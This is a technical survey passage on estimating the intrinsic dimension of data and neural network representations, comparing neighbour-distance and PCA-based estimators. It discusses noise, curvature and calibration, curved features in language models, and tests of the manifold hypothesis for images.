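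The maximum-likelihood estimator had a smaller error. On a nearly straight stretch, a point's ten nearest neighbours are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 intervals away. The formula then gives 1.4 regardless of the spacing, and 1.2 with twenty neighbours. The spanning tree gave the right answer because its length is the length of the helix.

Grids, rounded values and regularly sampled recordings can produce similar ties. A warning sign is a large share of ratios very close to 1, alongside ratios much larger than expected for the fitted dimension.

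### A circle with an estimated dimension of 18.7

Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, calibrated TwoNN on spheres of dimension 1 to 8 in 32 coordinates before using it on a small network's activations. Each sphere had 500 points and noise of 0.05. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, and a true dimension of 1 came out as 18.7.

Adly attributes the failure to small samples, curvature and the high ambient dimension, but none of these explains the result for dimension 1. A sphere of dimension 1 is a circle. With 500 points on a circle of radius 1, each point's nearest neighbour is about 0.006 away, and the circle is practically straight over that distance. High ambient dimension has no effect by itself.

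Noise is the more likely cause. Noise alone separates any two points by about $0.05 \times \sqrt{2 \times 32} = 0.4$, more than 60 times the distance between neighbours on the circle. About 64 other points lie within 0.4 along the circle, and the noise mostly determines which of them is nearest. So TwoNN is measuring the noise, which fills all 32 dimensions. The estimate is below 32 because estimates of high dimensions are usually too low.

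Using more distant neighbours would improve the estimate, but collecting more data would not, since it would bring neighbours closer together. Without noise, the 100th and 200th neighbours of a point on this circle are about 0.62 and 1.18 away. Noise raises these distances to 0.74 and 1.24, and the dimension estimated from their ratio is about 1.3.

The same comparison works for any dataset. If $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ is not well below the distance to the neighbours an estimator uses, the estimate mostly reflects noise.

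### Benchmarks from the two 2025 surveys

The surveys agree that neighbour-distance estimators are less affected by curvature than local PCA is. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux varied the radius of a five-dimensional sphere from 0.01 to 100, and none of the eight estimates changed much. This is partly because rescaling a set leaves all the ratios of distances unchanged, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of curvature. In their more informative test, on a set whose curvature varies from place to place, all the estimates became worse as the variation increased, and those from the two PCA-based methods worsened most. Binnie and colleagues found that on a torus, larger neighbourhoods made local PCA overestimate more often but made the maximum-likelihood estimator more accurate.

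Noise raised every estimate in the tests by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux. TwoNN and DANCo, which also uses the angles between neighbours, were the most sensitive. Part of the difference comes from the settings, because DANCo used neighbourhoods of 10 points and the others used 100. As with local PCA, larger neighbourhoods reduce the error from noise but increase the error from curvature. If the noise separates points by about as much as the reach of the manifold, no neighbourhood size works.

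Published results on noise need careful comparison because the noise levels may be defined differently. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) compares its new method, L2N2, with figures from the survey by Binnie and colleagues, using 2,500 points from a six-dimensional sphere in 11 coordinates. With noise of 0.01, TwoNN's estimate rises from 5.85 to 8.58, while L2N2's rises only from 6.10 to 6.16. Both methods use the same ratios of neighbour distances. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 should hardly affect either, since it shifts points that are about 0.37 apart by only 0.05 relative to each other. The TwoNN figure probably comes from noise with a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. At that level L2N2 gives 8.48, so the comparison does not show that L2N2 resists noise better.

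The effect of sample size depends on the dimension. Binnie and colleagues found that for sets with fewer than six dimensions, TwoNN, Gride and the spanning tree were often accurate with 625 or 1,250 points, while the maximum-likelihood estimator and local PCA needed 2,500 to 5,000. More points helped little in high dimensions. For the 70-dimensional cube, increasing the sample from 625 to 5,000 points raised the spanning-tree estimate from 40.3 to 41.6.

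Their results also show how much published accuracy depends on tuning. They compared how well each estimator performed with its best setting for each dataset and with one setting for all datasets. The gap was often small for TwoNN, Gride and the spanning tree, which have only one or two settings to adjust. It was larger for methods that depend on neighbourhood size, where a bad setting can make it impossible to return the correct dimension. WODCap, which counts how many neighbours two nearby points share, needs neighbourhoods of about 528 points to return a dimension of 20 and would need about $2.6 \times 10^{14}$ to return 200.

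No method in the survey was satisfactory on curved sets with more than six dimensions. Binnie and colleagues recommend trying several estimators and settings.

### Newer estimators

L2N2 changes how the TwoNN ratios $\mu$ are averaged. If $\ln\mu$ has the distribution that TwoNN assumes, the average of $-\ln\ln\mu$ is $\ln d + 0.577$, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. L2N2 therefore estimates $d$ by averaging $-\ln\ln\mu$ over all points, subtracting 0.577 and taking the exponential. Ong and colleagues proved that the average converges to $\ln d + 0.577$ for any density that stays between two positive limits on a smooth manifold. The double logarithm keeps ratios very close to 1 from dominating the average.

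L2N2's estimate converges slowly in high dimensions, so its formula is adjusted for each sample size using Gaussian data of known dimension. On spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions, L2N2's estimates were close to the true dimension, while those from TwoNN, Gride and the maximum-likelihood estimator were too low. The table shows the average percentage error on 24 standard test sets. The other methods used the settings that worked best on this benchmark, while L2N2 used settings from the Gaussian data.

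| Estimator | 625 points | 5,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| L2N2 | 13.0 | 9.3 |
| TwoNN | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| Gride | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| Spanning tree (persistent homology) | 18.9 | 10.7 |
| Maximum likelihood | 22.3 | 11.7 |
| ESS | 23.3 | 14.9 |
| DANCo | 27.2 | 17.0 |
| Local PCA | 32.3 | 18.4 |

The gain over TwoNN is about one percentage point. To fit the adjustment, a user has to choose a range of dimensions, which requires a rough idea of the data's dimension beforehand. Ong and colleagues used 1 to 20 for this benchmark and 10 to 40 for most of their real datasets.

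The ranking also depends on how error is measured. ESS estimates dimension from the angles between the directions to a point's neighbours. The average sine of these angles is 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.79 in three, and it approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Binnie and colleagues single out ESS as strong on everything except curved sets, particularly in high dimensions. It does worse in the table partly because small mistakes on one-dimensional sets produce large percentage errors. For example, an estimate of 1.1 for a curve is a 10% error.

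CA-PCA is a version of local PCA that fits a curved patch to each neighbourhood instead of a flat one. In the tests by Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, its estimates stayed stable across neighbourhood sizes from 5 to 750, and it needed fewer points than ordinary local PCA. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) corrects the evidence from distances and from angles separately, instead of correcting only the final dimension estimate.

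### Calibrating on synthetic data

The errors depend on the sample size, the noise, the settings and the shape of the set, so the best check is to run the same estimator on synthetic data that resemble the real data but have a known dimension:

1. Record the number of points, the number of coordinates, the estimator's settings and the median distance to the nearest neighbour, as a fraction of the cloud's overall size.
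2. Generate sets with the same number of points and coordinates for a range of known dimensions, such as 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40. Use several shapes, including a sphere, which has no edge, a cube, which has many, and a set that curves through most of the coordinates.
3. Add noise at several levels. Choose them by comparing $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ with the distance between neighbours. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* likewise sets its noise relative to neighbourhood size, at five levels from 0 to 0.4.
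4. Apply the same preprocessing and the same code to at least 20 random samples of each set, and record the average estimate and its spread.
5. Repeat the estimates on subsamples, so that you can compare the whole curve of estimates against sample size with the curve for the real data.
6. Decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable. Adly set a limit of 50% on the average relative error, and drew no conclusions from the network's estimates when TwoNN exceeded it.
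7. Report every true dimension whose synthetic estimates match the real one, rather than only the closest match.

The last step can leave a wide range. These are the spanning-tree estimates that Binnie and colleagues obtained from 2,500 noise-free points.

| Set | True dimension | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Curved set in 72 coordinates | 12 | 13.8 |
| Cube | 17 | 14.1 |
| Another curved set in 72 coordinates | 18 | 14.5 |
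| Flat set | 20 | 15.3 |

An estimate of about 14 from 2,500 points is therefore compatible with a true dimension from 12 to nearly 20 if we know nothing about the shape of the set. The standard deviation between repeated samples was only about 0.4, so repeating the measurement would not reveal how wide that range is.

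## When linear and nonlinear estimates disagree

Component counts and neighbour-distance estimates of the same vectors often differ by a factor of ten or more. Curvature, noise, separate clusters and sparse straight features can all raise the component count far above the neighbour-distance estimate, though researchers usually take such a gap as a sign that the points lie on a strongly curved manifold.

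### A component count is not a bound

Researchers commonly assume that data are $d$-dimensional if $d$ components explain a chosen share of the variance. *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) describes this assumption and warns that it can give too high or too low a dimension for curved or noisy objects. Both errors can be large.

A linear estimate can be too high. A smaller version of the curve of sines and cosines from the start of the report, with the 100 coordinates $\cos k\theta$ and $\sin k\theta$ for $k = 1, \dots, 50$, has intrinsic dimension 1. Its variance is spread equally over all 100 directions, so it takes 90 principal components to reach 90% of the variance. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports a smaller overestimate in trained networks. The features lie close to a plane but follow a curve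 within it, so they need two components even though they have one degree of freedom.

Counting principal components up to a variance threshold can give too low a dimension. Suppose a Gaussian cloud has variance 100 along one direction and 0.1 along each of 50 others. The total variance is 105, so the first component holds 95.2% of it, and a 95% threshold gives a dimension of 1 when the cloud has 51. Even a 99% threshold gives only 41.

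Lee, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* that the intrinsic dimension is always at most the linear dimension. This is true if the linear dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing every point. But they measure it by the component count at 99% of the variance, which can be smaller than the intrinsic dimension, as the second example shows.

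A nonlinear estimate can also be unexpectedly higher than a linear one. In Adly's calibration, TwoNN gave 18.7 for a noisy circle in 32 coordinates. If the circle has radius 1, its two directions hold 93% of the variance, so PCA needs only 2 components to reach 90%.

### The rise and fall in image networks

The best-known gap between linear and nonlinear estimates comes from image classifiers. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) applied TwoNN to the layers of convolutional networks. TwoNN estimates dimension from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The first network tested was a VGG-16 fine-tuned on 1,440 rendered images of 40 objects. The estimate rose at the first pooling layer and fell at every later one. At the fourth pooling layer, which has roughly 100,000 units, it was about 19.

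Ansuini and colleagues then tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each of seven categories, they estimated the dimension from 500 images. The estimates for the VGG and ResNet families peaked at 100 to 120 between 20% and 40% of the way through the network and ended near 10 at the output. The researchers treat values above about 20 as lower bounds, because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions.

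For the last hidden layer, the estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet. They were computed from about 2,000 training images from all categories, yet they predicted the networks' top-5 error on test images, with a correlation of 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. (Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct category is not among the network's five best guesses.)

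The correlation may have a simpler explanation than a low-dimensional manifold. If the 2,000 images were spread evenly over 1,000 categories, each image had only one other from its own category. A network that separates categories well places those two images close together and all others farther away, which raises the ratio of the two distances and lowers the TwoNN estimate. A small increase in the ratio would be enough, since a median ratio of 1.028 corresponds to an estimate of 25 and a median of 1.059 to an estimate of 12.

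Ansuini and colleagues also ran PCA on the same layers, after scaling every unit to variance 1. The eigenvalues fell smoothly, with no gap. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, about 200 components were needed to explain 90% of the variance, while TwoNN estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18.

To check that the gap between the linear and nonlinear estimates was not an error in TwoNN, Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real activations. The TwoNN estimate for the real activations was low and hardly changed with sample size, while the estimate for the Gaussian points was far higher and kept rising as they added points. The low estimate therefore reflects some structure in the activations beyond their covariance. They concluded that this structure is curvature, but separate clusters would also differ from a Gaussian cloud in this way.

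The principal component counts followed a similar course over the layers in a trained VGG-16 and in a copy with random weights. The TwoNN estimates were nearly flat in the random network but rose and fell in the trained one, so only TwoNN showed an effect of training. Training raised the TwoNN estimate in the middle layers and lowered it in the last.

Training on random labels had the opposite effect at the end of the network. A small network learned shuffled labels for handwritten digits perfectly, which it could do only by memorising them. Its estimated intrinsic dimension grew in the second half of the layers and came close to the number of units in the output layer.

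### Why the estimate rises in early layers

With correct labels, the same small network did not show the early rise. Ansuini and colleagues produced one by brightening each image by a random amount, up to 100 units, applied equally to all its pixels. TwoNN's estimate for the images fell from about 13 to about 3. The network trained on them still classified about 98% correctly, and its estimates now rose in the early layers before falling. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that photographs also vary strongly in brightness and contrast, which have little to do with the category, and that early layers remove this variation.

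The intrinsic dimension of the images cannot have fallen, because extra brightness does not remove any of the ways in which digits differ. The added brightness changed the shape of the cloud of images at the distances TwoNN uses. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it spreads the 784-pixel images over a length of $100 \times \sqrt{784} = 2{,}800$, while two unmodified digits are typically about 10 apart, so the cloud is long and thin. With 2,000 images, only about 14 others are within 10 units of a given image along the brightness direction, so brightness largely determines which images are neighbours.

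The rise in the early layers of the network is not a rise in intrinsic dimension either. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* proves this for networks whose layers are Lipschitz functions, which multiply the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor $L$. Linear layers, pooling, the usual activation functions and common normalisation layers all have this property. Box counting shows why the dimension cannot rise. If $N$ small boxes cover a set, their images cover the set's image, and each image is at most $L$ times as wide as its box. So as the boxes shrink, the number needed to cover the set's image cannot grow at a faster rate than the number needed to cover the set itself. A layer can therefore lower the dimension, for example by flattening a surface into a curve, but cannot raise it.

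The proof also covers data that lie on several separate manifolds, such as one for each category. Even so, the estimates for individual ImageNet categories in a ResNet-34 rose in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer, who wrote the paper, found that the estimates rise and fall with the entropy of the covariance eigenvalues. They conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how evenly the variance is spread across directions.

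This result fits the brightness experiment. A layer that shrinks the brightness direction adds no dimension, but it makes the differences in shape large enough to affect which points are neighbours. The result fits less well with Ansuini's comparison of trained and untrained networks, in which the component count did not show the pattern that TwoNN showed. Both results can hold because the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance depends much more on the tail of the spectrum than entropy does.

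### Two replies on the curved-manifold reading

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023), Harley, Stinis and colleagues argued that PCA is more informative than Ansuini's result suggests. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and projected each block's activations onto the first few principal components. They trained simple classifiers on the projections, including one that takes a vote among the ten nearest neighbours and one that chooses the nearest category average. With both of these, about 100 components were enough to reach the best accuracy in every block, and two or three gave 90% of the best accuracy in the last three blocks. Throughout the second half of the network, the components needed for 90% of the best accuracy held only 20% to 40% of the variance.

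Harley and colleagues infer that the manifold may be highly curved but most likely lies in a flat space of relatively few dimensions. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a classifier can ignore a direction along which the points still vary, so 100 components can be enough for classification without containing the manifold. A third classifier, a support vector machine that separates categories with flat boundaries, also kept improving in the earlier blocks as the researchers added low-variance components, so those components hold information about the category. The experiment does show that a 90% threshold is a poor guide to how many directions a task needs.

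Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, measured curvature directly. This requires many points close together, which CIFAR-10 lacks, so they made 1,024 near-copies of each image by removing different combinations of its ten weakest singular components. They passed the copies through the network and fitted a curved patch to the resulting points at each layer. In a ResNet-18, the average curvature rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output, with a long plateau around 0.1 in between.

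The strong curvature at the output agrees with what Ansuini and colleagues suspected. But the relative gap between the component count and the TwoNN estimate did not follow the curvature from layer to layer. The gap was large in both of the first two layers, although the curvature was tiny in the first and much higher in the second. A large gap therefore did not reliably indicate a strongly curved layer.

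The curvature figures have weaknesses too. The near-copies sample only the directions in which an image loses fine detail, and the fitting method uses the TwoNN estimate as its dimension. Shrinking all activations to a tenth of their size makes the curvature ten times as large but leaves the component count and the TwoNN estimate unchanged. Some of the mismatch could therefore come from differences in activation size between layers.

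### Curved features in language models

Researchers have found that language models represent some individual quantities along curves. The clearest case is the position in a line of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires the model to track how many characters the current line has so far.

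Hidden states after an early layer were averaged for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six principal components explained 95% of their variance. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1, since the count fixes the position on it. A linear readout still predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so accurate linear prediction does not show that a quantity lies along a straight line.

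Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between keeping neighbouring counts distinct and avoiding very long vectors. If 150 counts are spaced one unit apart on a straight line, the two ends are 149 units apart. Around a circle with the same spacing, no two points are more than 48 units apart. Bending the curve through more dimensions makes it even more compact.

PCA can also produce meaningless smooth curves, as it did for the random walk, so the evidence that the model uses this curve comes from interventions. Removing the leading directions of the averages from the hidden states hurt the model's predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was not. Replacing the average for the true count with that for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

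Averaging removes everything else in the hidden states, so the result does not mean that the states themselves are one-dimensional. The curve also has no simple formula. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's averages for counts from 20 to 300 with an ideal helix, which explained only 18% of the variance.

For whole numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, did find that a formula works well. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ as a fixed matrix times

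$$\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right].$$

This generalised helix combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. It has nine coordinates, one of which is always zero for whole numbers, so a single quantity spreads over up to eight directions. Distances between neighbours might not reveal that only one quantity is varying. Consecutive numbers are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, so 47 could be closer to 57 than to 48.

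To test whether the model uses the helix, they ran the model on one sum, replaced the first number's hidden state with the helix's approximation of the hidden state for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. The table compares this with inserting the full hidden state or its first nine principal components. Larger values mean a stronger effect.

| Task | Full hidden state | Nine components | Helix |
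|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix did better than the nine principal components on addition and subtraction, even though no other nine directions keep more variance. It did worse on three of the other tasks, so the hidden states probably contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

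Hidden states arranged in a circle may not lie on a continuous curve. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that hidden states for the seven days of the week form a circle in calendar order, and that phrases such as "early morning" shift a day towards the one before it. This suggested that the circle represents continuous time. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that it behaves more like seven separate states.

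Most of the tests on Llama-3.1-8B looked for anything the model represents between two neighbouring days on the circle. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving a hidden state halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence expressed uncertainty between two days, the hidden state moved inwards from one of the days instead of around the circle.

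Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 short excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. The states for a single day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted that common shift, seven distinct clusters remained. A smooth curve through the seven averages therefore does not show whether the model uses the points between them.

*The geometry of cognition* (2026), a neuroscience review, uses the word "manifold" more strictly. It calls a structure found by a linear method a subspace unless the structure is reproducible, has a nonlinear or topological form, and demonstrably constrains the activity. The arcs of the weekday circle do not meet the last condition, although the model may still use the seven states on the circle.

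### Form and meaning in composed sentences

Lee and colleagues used the gap between linear and nonlinear estimates to study what each responds to. They built sentences from a fixed template with 12 word categories of 50 words each. In one version, they chose every word independently. In the others, they tied neighbouring words together in groups of two, three or four, so that choosing one word fixed the rest of its group. They also made a copy of each version with the words shuffled. They then estimated the dimension of the last-token hidden states in seven Pythia models, using TwoNN for the nonlinear estimate and the number of principal components that explain 99% of the variance for the linear one.

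TwoNN gave values on the order of 10, while the component count was on the order of 1,000. The component count grew in proportion to the model's width, but the TwoNN estimate hardly changed. Shuffling the words lowered the TwoNN estimate and raised the component count.

Lee and colleagues then compared the linear component count and the nonlinear TwoNN estimate with each dataset's size after gzip compression, a rough measure of how varied its word sequences are. The rank correlation between compressed size and component count was between 0.86 and 0.96 in five of the seven models, 0.47 in another, and −0.50 in the 160-million-parameter model. For TwoNN, all seven correlations were between −0.20 and 0.05. The researchers conclude that linear dimension encodes the form of the sentences and nonlinear dimension their meaning.

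TwoNN could still respond to form despite the near-zero correlations. In every layer, its estimates were higher for the versions with freer word choice, whether or not the text was shuffled. Freer word choice and shuffling both make the text harder to compress, but the first raises TwoNN's estimates and the second lowers them, so the two effects largely cancel. Changes during training are better evidence that meaning plays a role. Early on, TwoNN's estimates differed clearly between the versions even for shuffled text. After about step 1,000, when the models' scores on language tests began to climb, that difference shrank for shuffled text but remained for normal sentences.

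The component count can rise with word variety even without curvature. Suppose each hidden state were the sum of one fixed vector for each of the 12 chosen words. The vectors for the fifty words in one category span at most 49 directions around their average, so the whole set would span at most $12 \times 49 = 588$. If the words are tied in groups of four, only three choices are independent, and the maximum falls to $3 \times 49 = 147$. The real counts were higher, but this model ranks the versions correctly.

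Linear and nonlinear estimates also diverge across layers. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) reports that in most language models, TwoNN falls with depth while the effective rank of the whole point cloud rises. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* found that for attention heads in vision transformers, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance was close to the TwoNN estimate in early layers, but the ratio between them grew towards the output.

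### Separating curvature from other causes

Noise can make linear and nonlinear estimates differ about a hundredfold even when the signal is perfectly flat. Suppose 10,000 points fill ten flat directions with variance 1 each, and noise with a total variance of 1 is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates. It takes 10 principal components to explain 90% of the variance and 1,844 to explain 95%. TwoNN gives roughly 15 to 20, because the noise adds 2 to every squared distance, about as much as the squared distance between neighbours in the noise-free data.

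The Gaussian control that Ansuini and colleagues used distinguishes this case from curvature. We draw as many Gaussian points as there are data points, with the same covariance, and run TwoNN on both sets. In the example, the two estimates agree because the data are Gaussian. If the estimate for real data is much lower than the estimate for the control, noise and unequal variances do not explain the gap.

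Separate clusters can also make the two estimates disagree. Suppose instead that the 10,000 points form 200 tight clusters of 50, each a small flat patch of five dimensions, with centres equally far out along 200 perpendicular directions. Nearly all the variance lies between the centres and is spread evenly over 199 directions, so PCA needs 180 components to capture 90% of it, while TwoNN gives about 5. The Gaussian control can't distinguish clusters from a curved set, because its estimate would be far higher than the data's in both cases.

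Measuring each cluster separately removes the gap between the linear and nonlinear estimates, but so would cutting a curved sheet into 200 small pieces, because small pieces are nearly flat. A minimum spanning tree of the data shows whether the pieces are really separate. For the 200 clusters, 199 of its edges are far longer than the rest, while a well-sampled connected sheet has no such group of long edges.

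For labelled data, we can also repeat both estimates within each label. Ansuini and colleagues describe their component counts for each layer as coming from single object categories, so separation between categories probably does not explain the gap between 200 and 18, though clusters within a category still could.

**Sparse straight features.** If 20 concepts have perpendicular directions and each point contains exactly one concept, with a strength between 0 and 1, the points form a star of 20 straight arms. The intrinsic dimension is 1 everywhere except at the centre, but capturing 90% of the variance takes 18 principal components. If two concepts occur in the same point, the arms become flat two-dimensional pieces.

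With many concepts, there are too many pieces to sample. Choosing 10 active concepts from 1,000 gives about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations, so two points in a dataset will almost never share a piece. Neighbour distances are then measured between points on different pieces, so the estimate may not be near 10.

A sparse autoencoder can fit a curve well, so a good fit does not show that features are straight. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten sparse features closely reproduced the 150 average states for the character count, with only mild kinks, because two or three neighbouring features were active at a time. Which features are active together is more informative than the fit. On a curve, each feature is active mainly with its neighbours, so the features form a chain or a ring. Independent straight features have no such order, and any two are active together about as often as their separate frequencies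 predict.

Linear and curved descriptions of hidden states can be compatible. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) treats hidden states as sparse sums of concept directions and shows that correlations between the directions' strengths can produce curved structure. For example, two directions with strengths $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ trace a circle as $\theta$ varies.

To test directly for curvature, we run PCA on neighbourhoods of different sizes and, in each one, divide the variance across the main directions by the variance along them. If a smooth curve causes the variance across them, halving the neighbourhood's width cuts this ratio to about a quarter, as with the arcs of a circle in local PCA. If noise causes it, the ratio becomes about four times as large. If the data form clusters or straight pieces, the ratio stays close to zero until the neighbourhood reaches the next cluster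 or piece, and then it jumps.

This test works best for sets with one or two degrees of freedom, such as the character-count averages, because in high dimensions the smaller neighbourhood contains almost no points. *How to track your tangent space* found that PCA on nearest neighbours gave very noisy estimates of the local directions of hidden states, but that calculating how small changes to the prompt would pass through the network recovered those directions accurately. Because this calculation starts from the prompt, it can miss structures that appear only in the middle layers, such as the weekday circle.

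## Testing whether the data lie on a manifold

An estimator returns a dimension even for points that do not lie on a manifold. Suppose half of the points fill a disc and the other half lie along a curve attached to its edge. The logarithm of the ratio of each point's second-nearest to nearest neighbour distance averages 1/2 on the disc and 1 on the curve. The overall average is 0.75, and its reciprocal gives an estimated dimension of about 1.3. No part of the set has that dimension, but this cannot be seen from the estimate alone, so the manifold assumption needs a separate test.

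### A test with a guarantee

Fefferman and colleagues proved that such a test is possible in principle. The user supplies the four numbers that define the hypothesis (dimension $d$, maximum volume $V$, minimum reach $\tau$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$) and an acceptable error probability $\delta$. The points must be independent draws from a distribution inside a ball of radius 1. The algorithm then returns one of two statements:

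- Some manifold with volume at most $CV$ and reach at least $\tau/C$ lies within a mean squared distance of $C\varepsilon$.
- No manifold with volume at most $V/C$ and reach at least $C\tau$ lies within a mean squared distance of $\varepsilon/C$.

At least one of these statements is always true, and the algorithm returns a true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Both can be true at once. For example, if $C$ is 10, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the best permitted manifold is at a mean squared distance of 0.01, either answer is correct. A larger $C$ widens the range of distances for which both are true. $C$ depends only on $d$, but the paper gives no value for it. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* says the test cannot be used in practice because of the missing constants.

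The number of points needed is on the order of

$$n = \frac{N_p \ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_p = V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^d} + \frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right).$$

The number of points required does not depend on the ambient dimension, so in theory photographs need no more points than short vectors. But the other quantities make the number enormous. For a surface ($d = 2$) with $V = 10$, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $N_p$ is 11,000 and $n$ is about four trillion. The number of arithmetic operations is $\exp\left(C\,(V/\tau^d)\, n \ln(1/\tau)\right)$, which has about four quadrillion digits even if $C$ is 1. The algorithm is slow because it searches a huge collection of arrangements of small cylinders, each marking out where a manifold might run. These are the proof's worst-case figures. Real data might need far fewer points and operations,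 but the proof gives no faster procedure.

*Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) describes a test that can be run in practice but has no theoretical guarantee. The test splits the data into smaller and smaller pieces, fits flat patches to them, and allows for several manifolds instead of one.

### Dimension estimates for images

A study cited by Fefferman and colleagues found that image patches of 3 by 3 pixels lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with no inside or outside. For whole photographs, most of the evidence for a manifold consists of dimension estimates.

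In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied the maximum-likelihood estimator, which uses each point's distances to its $k$ nearest neighbours, to seven standard image datasets.

| Dataset | Content | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
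| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 categories | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | faces | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Each ImageNet photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so even the largest estimate is tiny by comparison.

The estimates also show that the assumptions do not hold exactly. If density and dimension were constant around each point, the average estimate would be the same for every $k$, but every estimate rises between $k=3$ and $k=10$, and for CelebA it more than doubles. Noise and edges should make estimates fall as $k$ grows, because noise raises them at short distances and edges lower them at long ones. Near-duplicates could explain the rise, since several pictures of the same person or scene would put the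 nearest neighbour unusually close. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure the images resemble a sample from a manifold at all.

To check the estimator, they used BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. Setting all but ten of the numbers to zero gave pictures of dogs with an intrinsic dimension of at most 10, and the estimate settled near 10. This supports the estimator on data constructed to have a low dimension. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar check in which 120 numbers varied, and the estimate from 64,000 pictures was only 22. The true value is at most 120 and probably close to it, since 22 would be right only if most of the inputs had no effect on the picture.

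The dimension of generated images predicts how hard they are to learn. Pope and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two dog breeds apart in images generated from 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers that could vary freely. The classifiers needed more examples to reach the same error when the images had more free numbers. Enlarging the images without adding free numbers made little difference.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer another way to estimate dimension. Such a model learns, for any noisy image, the direction in which the probability of the data rises fastest. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that close to a manifold this direction points straight back to it, perpendicular to the surface. Their method has four steps:

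1. Make many copies of one data point, each with a little random noise.
2. Record the direction that the model gives for each copy.
3. Count the independent directions among them, by looking for the largest drop in the singular values.
4. Subtract this count from the ambient dimension.

For example, a surface in 100 coordinates has 98 directions perpendicular to it, so the method gives 2. On spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in 100 coordinates, it gave 11 and 51. On a curve winding through all 100 coordinates, it gave 1, while a method based on PCA gave 98.

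The same approach gives far higher estimates for handwritten digits than neighbour distances do. Kiani and colleagues obtained estimates from 66 for the digit 1 to 120 for the digit 2, compared with 7 to 13 for MNIST as a whole in the table above. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites values of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and calls the neighbour-based figures severe underestimates.

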